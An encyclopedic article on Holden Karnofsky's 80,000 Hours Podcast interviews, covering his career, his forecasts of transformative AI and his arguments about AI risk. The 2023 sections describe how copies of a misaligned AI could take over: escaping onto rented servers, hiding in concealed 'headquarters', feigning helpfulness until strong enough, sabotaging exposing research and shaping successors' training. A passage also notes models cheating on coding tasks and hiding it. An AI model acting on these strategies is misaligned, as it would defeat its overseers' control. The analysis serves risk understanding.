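# Holden Karnofsky's interviews about AI on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

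## Who Holden Karnofsky is and what the interviews cover

Holden Karnofsky is an American philanthropist and writer who works on AI safety at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Between 2018 and 2025 he gave four long interviews to the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which released them as five episodes. In the interviews about AI, he argued that this could be the most important century in history, that AI systems could take over without being smarter than humans, and that people who fear a takeover can reduce the risk by working at an AI company.

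80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its name refers to roughly the number of hours in a working life. On its podcast, Rob Wiblin and his colleagues interview guests about large social problems, often for three hours or more. The organisation also publishes transcripts.

### Basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based only on effects, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. The looser term AGI (artificial general intelligence) also appears in the interviews, usually for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

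Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on data and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot read a system's goals off its code. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded whenever its software passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. A model that tries to write good software but makes errors is unskilled rather than misaligned. Older texts use the terms "value alignment problem" and "Friendly" AI for the same subject.

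A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples.

### From GiveWell to Anthropic

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. They looked for charities with good evidence that a donation would save or improve many lives, such as those that hand out bed nets against malaria or deworming pills for children. In 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any sector. It became Open Philanthropy in 2014, with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna as its main funders. Karnofsky oversaw a team there that made billions of dollars in grants, in fields including pandemic control, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and AI safety, according to *#158* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and in 2021 he was writing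 a blog, Cold Takes.

His move out of grantmaking took about two years. On 23 February 2023, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would go on leave starting 8 March to try working directly on AI safety. He wanted to begin with safety standards, written expectations that AI companies would not build or release systems that tests showed were too dangerous. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, and though he put the chance at no more than even, that was too high for his comfort. He also said he had always hoped to help build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely.

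In July 2023, Karnofsky handed over the foundation's leadership and became its Director of AI Strategy rather than returning to his old job (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). The following April, he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He planned to study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe and how to catch early warning signs of them (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*).

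Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, which became public the next month when *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He was a "member of technical staff" under the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He worked mainly on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules linking the capabilities of its models to the protections it will apply.

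### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky heard about the risks of advanced AI in the same year he started GiveWell, and for a long time he did not think donors should do anything about them. The people who raised the subject with him later became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. They pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

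In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed off the discussion, but he also said that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He explained his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

Karnofsky (2012) first restated the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build a machine vastly more intelligent than people. It would try to maximise a "utility function", a formula that scores possible states of the world, and nobody would be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of possible values, so almost any formula would lead to disaster. Researchers therefore had to work out a "Friendly" one in advance.

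His first objection was that the remedy would fail. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, even after a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the institute's argument that its formula was safe. The argument might contain a mistake, or might rest on a definition of safety that left something out, as often happens in cryptography. The machine's model of the world might also have flaws that came to light only after it had begun to change things. In his experience, complex plans usually failed when nobody could test and adjust them.

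His second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer design. He distinguished "agents" from "tools". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. He wrote that nearly all software worked this way and that a very powerful AI could too, if its programmers left out the instruction to act. He added that people could use such a tool to study how to make agents safe. He thought the institute was adding to the danger by concentrating on agents.

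Some of its supporters replied that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the sensible response was to use security measures to stop people from launching dangerous systems.

He also had complaints about the organisation itself, including its lack of impressive endorsements and achievements. He rejected an argument he often heard from its donors, that with stakes this high even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a gift. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky ended by recommending against giving, but called reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent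 disaster) a fairly promising field that he meant to investigate.

### How he changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) said in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. A companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives a fuller account, which is largely about why so few people with relevant expertise shared the institute's worries.

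In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that every important topic had experts, and that the experts on AI risk had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at those counterarguments. He began to doubt his assumption after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in AI risk, or feared that talking about it would make them look unserious. They did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

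The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release. He thought its message was close to what the institute had been saying for years without much success, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew considerable praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher use anything like his own argument about tools. In early 2015, reports from a Future of Life Institute conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico convinced him that no field had the experts on this risk, and that AI researchers' silence had told him very little.

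He also learned more about the technology. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. His idea of a tool had also depended on people being able to see how a system reached its conclusions, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made that very hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

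An outsider can assess the technical part of this reversal more easily than the social part. Karnofsky's evidence about what AI researchers thought came partly from friends and their colleagues, and a reader who found the criticisms of *Superintelligence* persuasive would have had less reason to change their mind. Discovering that experts have no hidden rebuttal also doesn't show that the danger is real. Karnofsky wrote that he was not sure he had been right to change his mind and that he still had sympathy for people who held his earlier views.

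Karnofsky had also grown more impressed by the effective altruism community, which had taken up AI risk early, and less insistent on quick feedback. The second change came partly because he had found many cases in the history of philanthropy where people achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning well about the future. During 2015 he also revised his view of how soon transformative AI might come. Open Philanthropy funded a round of AI safety research grants that year, and in 2016 he called the field an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

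In their notes to the 2023 interview, Wiblin and Harris say Karnofsky took around 14 years to go from scepticism about AI risk to making it the focus of his work. Karnofsky says he had fully changed his mind by early 2015, about eight years after he first heard the idea. He made AI risk his full-time job about eight years after that.

When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2021, he described the same journey in moral terms. He had started with people dying of malaria because they lacked a $5 bed net, and kept asking whether he could help even more. That led him to animals in factory farms and then to people not yet born. He compared the result to avant-garde jazz, which can sound like noise to someone who has just discovered Louis Armstrong.

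### The interviews

| Episode | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| #21 | February 2018 | How philanthropists can do more good by taking big risks |
| #109 | August 2021 | The case that this could be the most important century |
| #110 | August 2021 | Choosing a career by aptitude |
| #158 | 31 July 2023 | How AIs no smarter than humans might take over, and what to do about it |
| #226 | 30 October 2025 (recorded 25 and 28 July) | Practical work on AI safety, and the case for working at Anthropic |

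Karnofsky gave the first interview while he led Open Philanthropy, which was then hiring. 80,000 Hours (2018) listed background reading for listeners, including the 2012 critique, the 2016 retraction and his essay on "hits-based giving", the practice of backing many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few very large successes.

Episodes #109 and #110 are two halves of one conversation. The first covers a series of articles from Cold Takes. In the second, Karnofsky gives career advice, mainly for young people who want to improve the long-run future. He says most people guess wrongly where they will be working in ten years, so it makes little sense to aim for one particular job. He suggests they instead pick a kind of work they might become very good at, such as research, management, software engineering or information security, and watch for signs of success, such as promotion.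 One of his examples is a project manager who ends up at an AI company and, by being a valuable employee, gets a say in some of its key decisions.

The 2023 interview (#158) lasts more than three hours and the 2025 interview (#226) more than four. Both cover topics well beyond AI risk. In the first, Karnofsky also explains his objections to strict utilitarianism and talks about being a parent. In the second, he discusses farm animal campaigns and AI companions. The 80,000 Hours episode index, whose newest entries date from July 2026, lists no later interview with him.

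### Interests disclosed on air

Karnofsky was on the staff of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, when he gave the 2021 and 2023 interviews. In 2021 he was helping to run the foundation. Wiblin disclosed the funding to listeners that year, and the notes to the 2023 episode disclosed it again. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy by the time of the 2025 interview.

The second interest is his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. In 2023, when Wiblin asked about the value of a careful AI company, Karnofsky first reminded listeners of the marriage and told them to "take that for what it's worth". In its notes to the later episode, *#226*, 80,000 Hours said that the marriage gave him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success and made it impossible for people to see him as independent, wherever he worked. Mathews and Goldman add that he was once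 roommates with Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive.

In the 2025 interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether his financial stake biased him. That stake has since become easier to measure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and CBS News put each co-founder's wealth at about $20 billion (*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, 2026). The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (2026), which would leave each with roughly $4 billion at that valuation.

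## 2021: the argument that this could be the most important century

Episode #109 covers *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays Karnofsky was then publishing on Cold Takes. His argument has four steps. In the long run, people or their successors could build a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy. If machines took over the work of research, progress that might otherwise take 100,000 years could take ten years, or even one. AI could make that possible this century. The people alive now may therefore influence what values that civilisation has and who controls it, perhaps for billions of years.

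Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that most of these ideas had been around for a long time and were not his own theory. He wrote the series because Open Philanthropy was committing a lot of money and talent to a hypothesis that nobody had set out in one place for sceptics to attack. His case requires a substantial probability that something enormous will happen soon, so evidence about AI can weaken it. He did not want to rely on the argument he had rejected in 2012, that with stakes this high even a tiny chance of success is enough.

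### Digital people

A digital person is a computer simulation that thinks and acts as a particular human being would. Karnofsky compared this to the American football player Jerry Rice, who looked a little more realistic in each year's Madden video game. If the simulation became perfect, the game would contain a digital person. He thinks this is possible because brains already process information in the necessary way, in a small space and with cheap materials, and he sees no reason why a computer couldn't do the same. He admitted that he couldn't prove it, and that Open Philanthropy had not investigated the question in depth.

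Digital people could be copied, run at different speeds and put in any virtual environment that can be programmed, as software already can. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he cared more about this than about immortality, which most fiction about digital people dwells on. An employer could make a thousand copies of its best worker, each one just back from holiday. Digital people could also live anywhere with metal, energy and a way to keep computers cool, so they could settle around stars that have no planet like Earth.

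The same control could make a society last. A president could program a virtual world to reset whenever he lost an election, then send out space probes to build more worlds with the same rule. A more careful founder could write human rights into the program instead. Karnofsky would not say whether a digital future was likely to be good or bad. He thought it might have no disease or violence, or might leave its inhabitants at the mercy of whoever ran the computers.

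Many people feel that a digital copy would have no experiences and so would not count morally. Karnofsky answers with a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a digital device that fires in exactly the same way. You notice nothing, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals and you keep having the same thoughts. The surgeon then replaces the rest of your neurons one by one. You never notice a change, and at the end you still insist that you are conscious.

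Karnofsky adds that his belief in his own consciousness has nothing to do with what his brain is made of. A digital copy of him would consider the same evidence and reach the same belief. He argues that if this belief has any connection to the truth, consciousness must depend on how a brain processes information and not on its material.

A sceptic can accept that the patient's behaviour would stay the same and still reject the conclusion, because the procedure guarantees the same reports of experience whether or not the experiences survive. Karnofsky called moral status for digital people only "the better bet", and said that rejecting it would change just some of his conclusions. If digital people turned out to be impossible, his confidence in an equally strange future would fall to about 50%.

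### Automating research

Digital people are one example of what very advanced science might produce. Karnofsky suggests that such science could come from what he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can do all the human work that advances science and technology.

He expects PASTA to set off a feedback loop. Researchers have ideas, and some of those ideas make computing cheaper or bring in money to buy more of it. If the researchers are themselves programs, more computing means more researchers, who have more ideas. The loop can't start if running one automated scientist costs as much as the whole world economy, but training an AI system usually costs far more than using it. Karnofsky's example for 80,000 Hours was AlphaGo, a program that became world-class at the board game Go by playing itself an enormous number of times. The amount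 spent on that training would also pay to run a great many copies. Similarly, a government that stretched its budget to spend $100 billion training one automated scientist could afford to run a large number of them.

Growth economists describe a similar loop in the past. For most of history, more food and goods supported more people, who thought of more ways to produce food and goods, so growth accelerated. The loop weakened once families began to have fewer children as they got richer. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the history of the world economy, and his projection reached infinite output this century. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky interprets that as the fastest growth possible until the economy reaches physical limits. He also notes that researchers disagree about whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve.

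The usual objection from economists is about bottlenecks. If a job needs several inputs, it can go only as fast as the slowest one allows. If a new drug took ten years to develop, including five years of clinical trials, instant laboratory research would only halve the total. Experiments, factories and regulators could slow an economy full of automated scientists in the same way.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, studied whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. In a report reviewed by outside economists, he concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible view sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth. This result is fairly modest, since failing to rule out transformative AI does not show that it will happen. Karnofsky's figures of ten years and one year were intuitions, and slow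 experiments or construction could lengthen them considerably. He also accepted that few transformative discoveries might remain.

### Why any future would make the present unusual

Karnofsky credits a more general objection to the philosopher William MacAskill. History contains many centuries, and a galactic civilisation would add vastly more, so anyone who claims their own is the most important needs a great deal of evidence. If humanity lasted a million centuries and nobody knew anything else about them, the chance that any given century was the most important would be one in a million.

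Karnofsky had felt the force of this for years. His reply is that the present already looks strange before anyone considers AI. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, which feels normal to people who have known nothing else. Karnofsky asks how long it could continue, adapting a calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias:

- At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years.
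- After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10^70.
- The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going far faster than light.
- Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

Some readers objected that growth doesn't have to use more material, because people might keep finding more creative ways to improve life with the same atoms. Karnofsky took up this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He doesn't rule this out, but says it would transform human life far more than anything in history so far, and so would hardly be business as usual.

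Karnofsky sees three main possibilities. In the first, growth slows and eventually stops, so people today live near the end of the fastest growth there will ever be. In the second, a catastrophe destroys civilisation or leaves it permanently poorer, and this could be the last century. In the third, growth speeds up until it reaches its limits. An economy that doubled every year could last at most about 250 years before it ran into the same problem with atoms, and one that doubled every month could last about 20.

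Even slow progress towards a galactic civilisation would make the present look odd. If people start building one within the next 100,000 years, those alive today are among the earliest intelligent beings in a history that could run for billions of years. Some people find this so unlikely that they suspect they are living in a computer simulation of an interesting period. Karnofsky took that possibility seriously, but concluded that it made little difference to what anyone should do.

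This reply meets part of MacAskill's objection. Karnofsky reckons the growth argument makes it likely that this will be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. That is a small share of all past and future centuries, but it doesn't single out the 21st. Karnofsky discusses one common reaction, "Call me in a few thousand years", in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* An unusual time also need not be an influential one. If growth simply fades, people now may not be able to do much about what follows. The case for this century in particular therefore depends on when AI arrives.

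### The forecasts of 2021

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, compared his own probabilities for transformative AI with the results of several other methods:

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall view | More than 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
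| Past effort to build AI | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The estimate in the last row is based only on how long people had been trying, how many researchers and how much computing the effort had involved, and the fact that it had not yet succeeded. The survey is less reliable than it looks, because researchers who answered a slightly different question gave much later dates.

The biological anchors method had the most influence on Karnofsky. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* that Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra developed it in a 169-page report after Open Philanthropy asked in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train an AI to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it.

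An AI model learns by making a huge number of attempts and adjusting its internal connections after each one. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains that Cotra estimated the cost of training from two quantities, one of which was the model's size. She compared the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with the connections between neurons in a brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had 175 billion parameters. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to be ten times the size of a human brain, in case engineers' designs were less efficient than evolution's.

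The other quantity was the length of each attempt. A person can tell a cat from a dog in a second but may need months to write a scientific paper, and a million attempts at the paper would cost far more. But a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay one sentence at a time. Nobody knew how many important tasks could be split up this way, and reviewers found this the most contentious part of the report.

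In 2021, training a model of that size on tasks that took days, weeks or months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, much more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and AI companies would eventually spend $1 trillion or more on a single model. She based her forecast on when companies could afford the training. She repeated the exercise with other assumptions, or "anchors", and combined the results. Even the largest anchor, the computation performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history, gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

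All this assumes that computing power is the main obstacle. Researchers might have enough computing power and still not know how to set up the training, or AI might need some kind of reasoning that current methods can't produce. Karnofsky replied that a missing breakthrough would make the forecast too early only if decades of well-funded research failed to find it. He also doubted that true understanding and pattern recognition are as distinct as critics claimed, since people's own understanding often fails in unfamiliar situations.

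Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky had criticised in 2012, attacked the report because he expected AI sooner. He thought comparisons with brains were useless for predicting when it would arrive, since engineers would find designs that used computation in a completely different way. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should expect human-level AI as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. He also found it suspicious that Cotra's central date was about 30 years away, because forecasters often put strong AI 30 years in the future.

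Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he heard, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to bound the date. If an expensive brute-force approach will be affordable by a certain year, somebody may well find a cheaper approach before then, so that year is a loose upper limit. Yudkowsky objected that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

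Other readers were put off by the lack of an expert consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was small and insular, and disclosed that he was co-chief executive of the foundation behind many of the reports. But he thought the world might not have decades to wait for a new academic field, and that wider attention was the best way to find any fatal flaw. The second reply gives even a sceptic a reason to engage because, unlike the first, it does not assume that the hypothesis has a fair chance of being true.

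### How the forecasts look in 2026

Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra's central estimate now looks about twenty years too late. She was roughly right about how fast spending would rise and computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to forecast that the effective computing power available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is the difference between a 600-fold increase and a 140,000-fold one. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

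Yudkowsky was more accurate about when AI would arrive than about how. Alexander finds that bigger training runs have kept producing better models and that no new paradigm has displaced deep learning. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he had in mind changes like the recent practice of letting a model reason at length before it answers. Either way, his argument that AI would probably arrive well before the 2050s has held up. Karnofsky's idea of an upper limit has also held up, but the limit was too loose to be much help to anyone planning for the 2020s.

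In the 2021 interview, Karnofsky also suggested tracking AI progress by whether AI can do everything a human can do in a given amount of time. He guessed that no AI could yet do everything a human can do in one second. He expected that to become possible as models approached the size of a human brain, followed by everything a human can do in 10 seconds and then 100.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, now publishes a similar measure. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is nearly a thousand times the 100 seconds Karnofsky mentioned.

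METR mostly tests software work, whereas Karnofsky was talking about anything a person could do. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a model needs to succeed only half the time. A model can therefore finish a day's programming and still fail at something that takes a person a minute. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that AI systems had mastered some very hard tasks while failing at trivial ones. Karnofsky was right about the direction of progress, but METR's results don't show that AI has passed his 100-second mark on every kind of task.

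Forecasters have mostly moved to earlier dates than Karnofsky's. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. In an older discussion, *AI Timelines*, Erdil's median was 40 years away for a less demanding milestone, AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs.

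The longest of these forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute poll in April and May 2026, which asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2047. These groups all forecast different things, and none used Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The deadline for his 2036 forecast is still ten years away. But his even odds by 2060, which struck many readers as wild in 2021, would now put him among the more cautious forecasters.

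### What anyone could do about it

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that there was a pretty good case against spending one's life on the most important century, because people did not yet know how to help. He funded and strongly supported alignment research, but could not say that it was making the world noticeably safer. Some people wanted the United States to build advanced AI as fast as possible, before China did. He worried that such a race was exactly how the situation might get out of control.

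He could at least rank the outcomes. The worst was a civilisation run by misaligned AI. A scramble between people for control of the future was somewhat better, and a negotiated peace was better again. The best was good-faith negotiation by people who took their time to think about what they wanted. Anything that made the better outcomes more likely was worth considering. He suggested, among other things, that nobody should build very large AI models without assurances that they would be safe and a plan for governing them, though he said the idea needed a lot more work. The idea resembles the safety standards he took up in 2023.

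## 2023: how AIs no smarter than humans could take over

In Wiblin and Harris's 2023 episode, Karnofsky said he could make the entire case for extreme concern about AI without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Many arguments that AI could overpower humanity begin with superintelligence, but he assumed that AI would become as capable as the most capable humans and stop there. Anyone with enough computers could copy such an AI, which is an important difference from people.

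Karnofsky preferred to make the argument with AIs no smarter than humans because people disagree so much about what superintelligence could do. Some expect it to invent superweapons or talk anyone into anything, while others think extra intelligence soon stops helping in an unpredictable world. Wiblin agreed that the emphasis on superintelligence had put many listeners off, and said he was partly to blame.

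### The argument from numbers

If a company trains one human-level AI, it can then run a very large number of copies on the same computers, because training takes far more computing power than running a single copy. The number of copies could then grow through the feedback loop Karnofsky described in 2021, with some copies making AI cheaper to run and others earning money for more computers. If the copies work together and have aims that conflict with ours, they could outnumber and outspend us, and we would lose control of the world.

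Karnofsky had estimated the size of this population in an earlier essay on his blog, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He adapted his figures from Cotra's biological anchors report and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
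- The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year each.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

Karnofsky chose both inputs to fit a world where AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times her central estimate of the computation available by then. Each choice multiplies the number of copies by ten, so using both of her central figures would give only about 3 million. But on her central assumptions, the computation available in 2036 would probably be too little to train the model. A model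 that needs more computation to train also requires more computers, which can then run more copies, and Karnofsky says her central assumptions as a whole would give a higher number than his.

The result measures the amount of work done, and the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. The same computers could run 300 million copies at a time if training took a year, or more than a billion if it took three months.

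Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given an estimate that accounts for speed. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, given the computing clusters projected for about 2027. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do the work of 10 million people. Five million copies at 100 times human speed would do the work of 500 million, which is more than Karnofsky's estimate.

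The introduction to the 2023 episode has a much larger number, "tens or hundreds of billions" of human-level AIs. That number is for all the computer hardware in the world, whereas the 300 million copies would need only the computing power used to train one model. Getting from 300 million to 30 billion would take a hundredfold increase in hardware, efficiency or a combination of the two. Karnofsky thought the copies' earnings and research could quickly bring their number into the billions, but he did not calculate how quickly.

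### Could people switch them off?

All these AIs would start out on computers that people own and can unplug. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. They could trade on financial markets, hire or blackmail people on Earth, and design weapons for their allies to build.

He thinks AIs could do the same, but they would need a safe place to run. In the Cold Takes essay he describes an AI "headquarters", with servers and factories that humans either don't know about or are hesitant to attack. Human allies might rent the property in their own names. The AIs might also exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. They might not need much trickery, because businesses and armies would have strong reasons to put AIs in charge of robots,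 vehicles and perhaps weapons.

Running only a few AIs might not remove the danger. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas Karnofsky draws on, compares the unused computing power to dry tinder. A single escaped AI could copy itself onto rented servers, earn money to rent more, and face little competition from other AIs.

Physical bottlenecks are a better objection to the takeover argument than AIs' lack of bodies, and economists also raise them against forecasts of explosive growth. Karnofsky accepted that construction and real-world experiments would slow some things down, which would give people more time to notice a takeover and respond. The argument is therefore strongest if people have given AIs machines, money and access before any conflict begins. He also said he "wouldn't really be that worried" if AI spent a decade just below human level, a decade at it and a decade slightly above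 it.

### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes in the essay that the AIs coordinate against humanity. He wanted to show that such an attack could succeed, and left to later posts the question of why AIs would attempt one. Some readers objected that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, so no one could dominate. He replied that this balance of power would not help if the AIs sided with each other against their owners.

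Copies of one model would probably have similar aims, because they had the same training. But copies with similar aims would still be rivals if each wanted the highest score for its own work. AIs with different aims can also have a common interest, just as rebels who disagree about everything else may join forces against a government.

In 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of the obstacles AIs would face probably involved coordination, for example between AIs at different companies. He still thought humanity would be in serious trouble if nearly all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. His argument therefore requires AIs to share an interest in ending human control, but they need not share other goals.

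It also requires most of the AIs, or most of their resources, to be on the same side. If obedient AIs greatly outnumber rebellious ones, people have the advantage in numbers. Karnofsky made this point in 2025, when he said that a side with 90% of the resources usually wins. Police, for instance, generally keep order even though they have to follow rules that criminals ignore. Wiblin suggested some exceptions, including biological weapons, which may be easier to use than to defend against, and a reckless company that gets far ahead of the rest.

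### The "do nothing" strategy

Karnofsky also considered what an AI should do if it wanted power but was not yet strong enough to seize it. He started from the idea that its best strategy might be to wait, and to be as helpful, honest and harmless as possible in the meantime. People would come to trust it, make it more capable and put it in charge of more things, until it was writing almost everyone's code and nobody could stop it when it acted.

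Wiblin pointed out that the developer might replace the AI before then with a model that didn't share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give it a deadline. It might try to interfere with the training of later models to make them more like itself, though it would then have to solve some of the alignment problem on its own. It might also sabotage research that could expose it. He thought releasing a bioweapon would be one of its worst options, because that would alarm everyone without giving it control. It might do better to befriend people and tell them it was being treated unfairly.

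He concluded that developers should watch AIs most closely when those AIs help train others. He also said that progress on alignment would leave a scheming AI less time to wait, and that treating AIs well would give them fewer grievances to exploit.

An AI that behaves perfectly until it can take over would be very hard to detect. In 2023 Karnofsky called a similar difficulty the "King Lear problem", after the king who gives his realm to the daughters who flatter him and finds out what they are like once they have power. Developers can test how an AI behaves when it can't take over, but that may not show them how it would behave if it could. This is a reason not to rely on good behaviour, but not evidence that any particular AI is scheming. Karnofsky also expected some AIs to be too irrational to wait until they could succeed, so there might be warning signs.

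### Is alignment everything?

Karnofsky told Wiblin in 2023 that he disagreed with both parts of the common view that misaligned AI will kill everyone and aligned AI will mean the problem is solved. He still considered misalignment the biggest single risk.

He thought even AIs that had taken over might let people live. If they were expanding across the galaxy, they would lose very little by leaving one planet alone, and they might have some small reason to do it, such as suspecting that they were in a simulation designed to test how they treated humans. Their training might also have partly worked, leaving them with a distorted version of what their developers wanted. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who had many children, and although people invented birth control, many still want children and love having them.

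Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the opposing case with several colleagues in *The Problem* (2025). They argue that AI won't stop at human level and that superintelligent AI is very likely to have the wrong goals. They expect human extinction because such an AI would be far more capable than the people trying to resist it. Someone who holds this view can also grant that sparing the Earth might take few of an AI's resources, but reply that an AI that cared nothing for people would need some reason to give up even those.

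Soares has also argued, in a dialogue with Karnofsky, that AI can't reach human-level intelligence without becoming power-seeking. Karnofsky didn't find this convincing. He distinguished misaligned AIs from those that are also determined to gain power, and noted that plenty of people with selfish or ugly desires do useful work and never try to rule the world. In July 2025 he said that AI models were clearly misaligned, since they sometimes cheated on programming tasks and hid it. But researchers had looked for models that tried to accumulate resources and found little evidence of this behavior. He warned that different training methods could change this.

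People also disagree about how long human-level AI will last before something much more capable replaces it. One commenter on *The Problem* argued that if AIs about as good as humans at broad skills exist for several years before superintelligence, people will face it in a crucially different world. Karnofsky's hopes depend on a period like this, though he thinks a few months might be enough.

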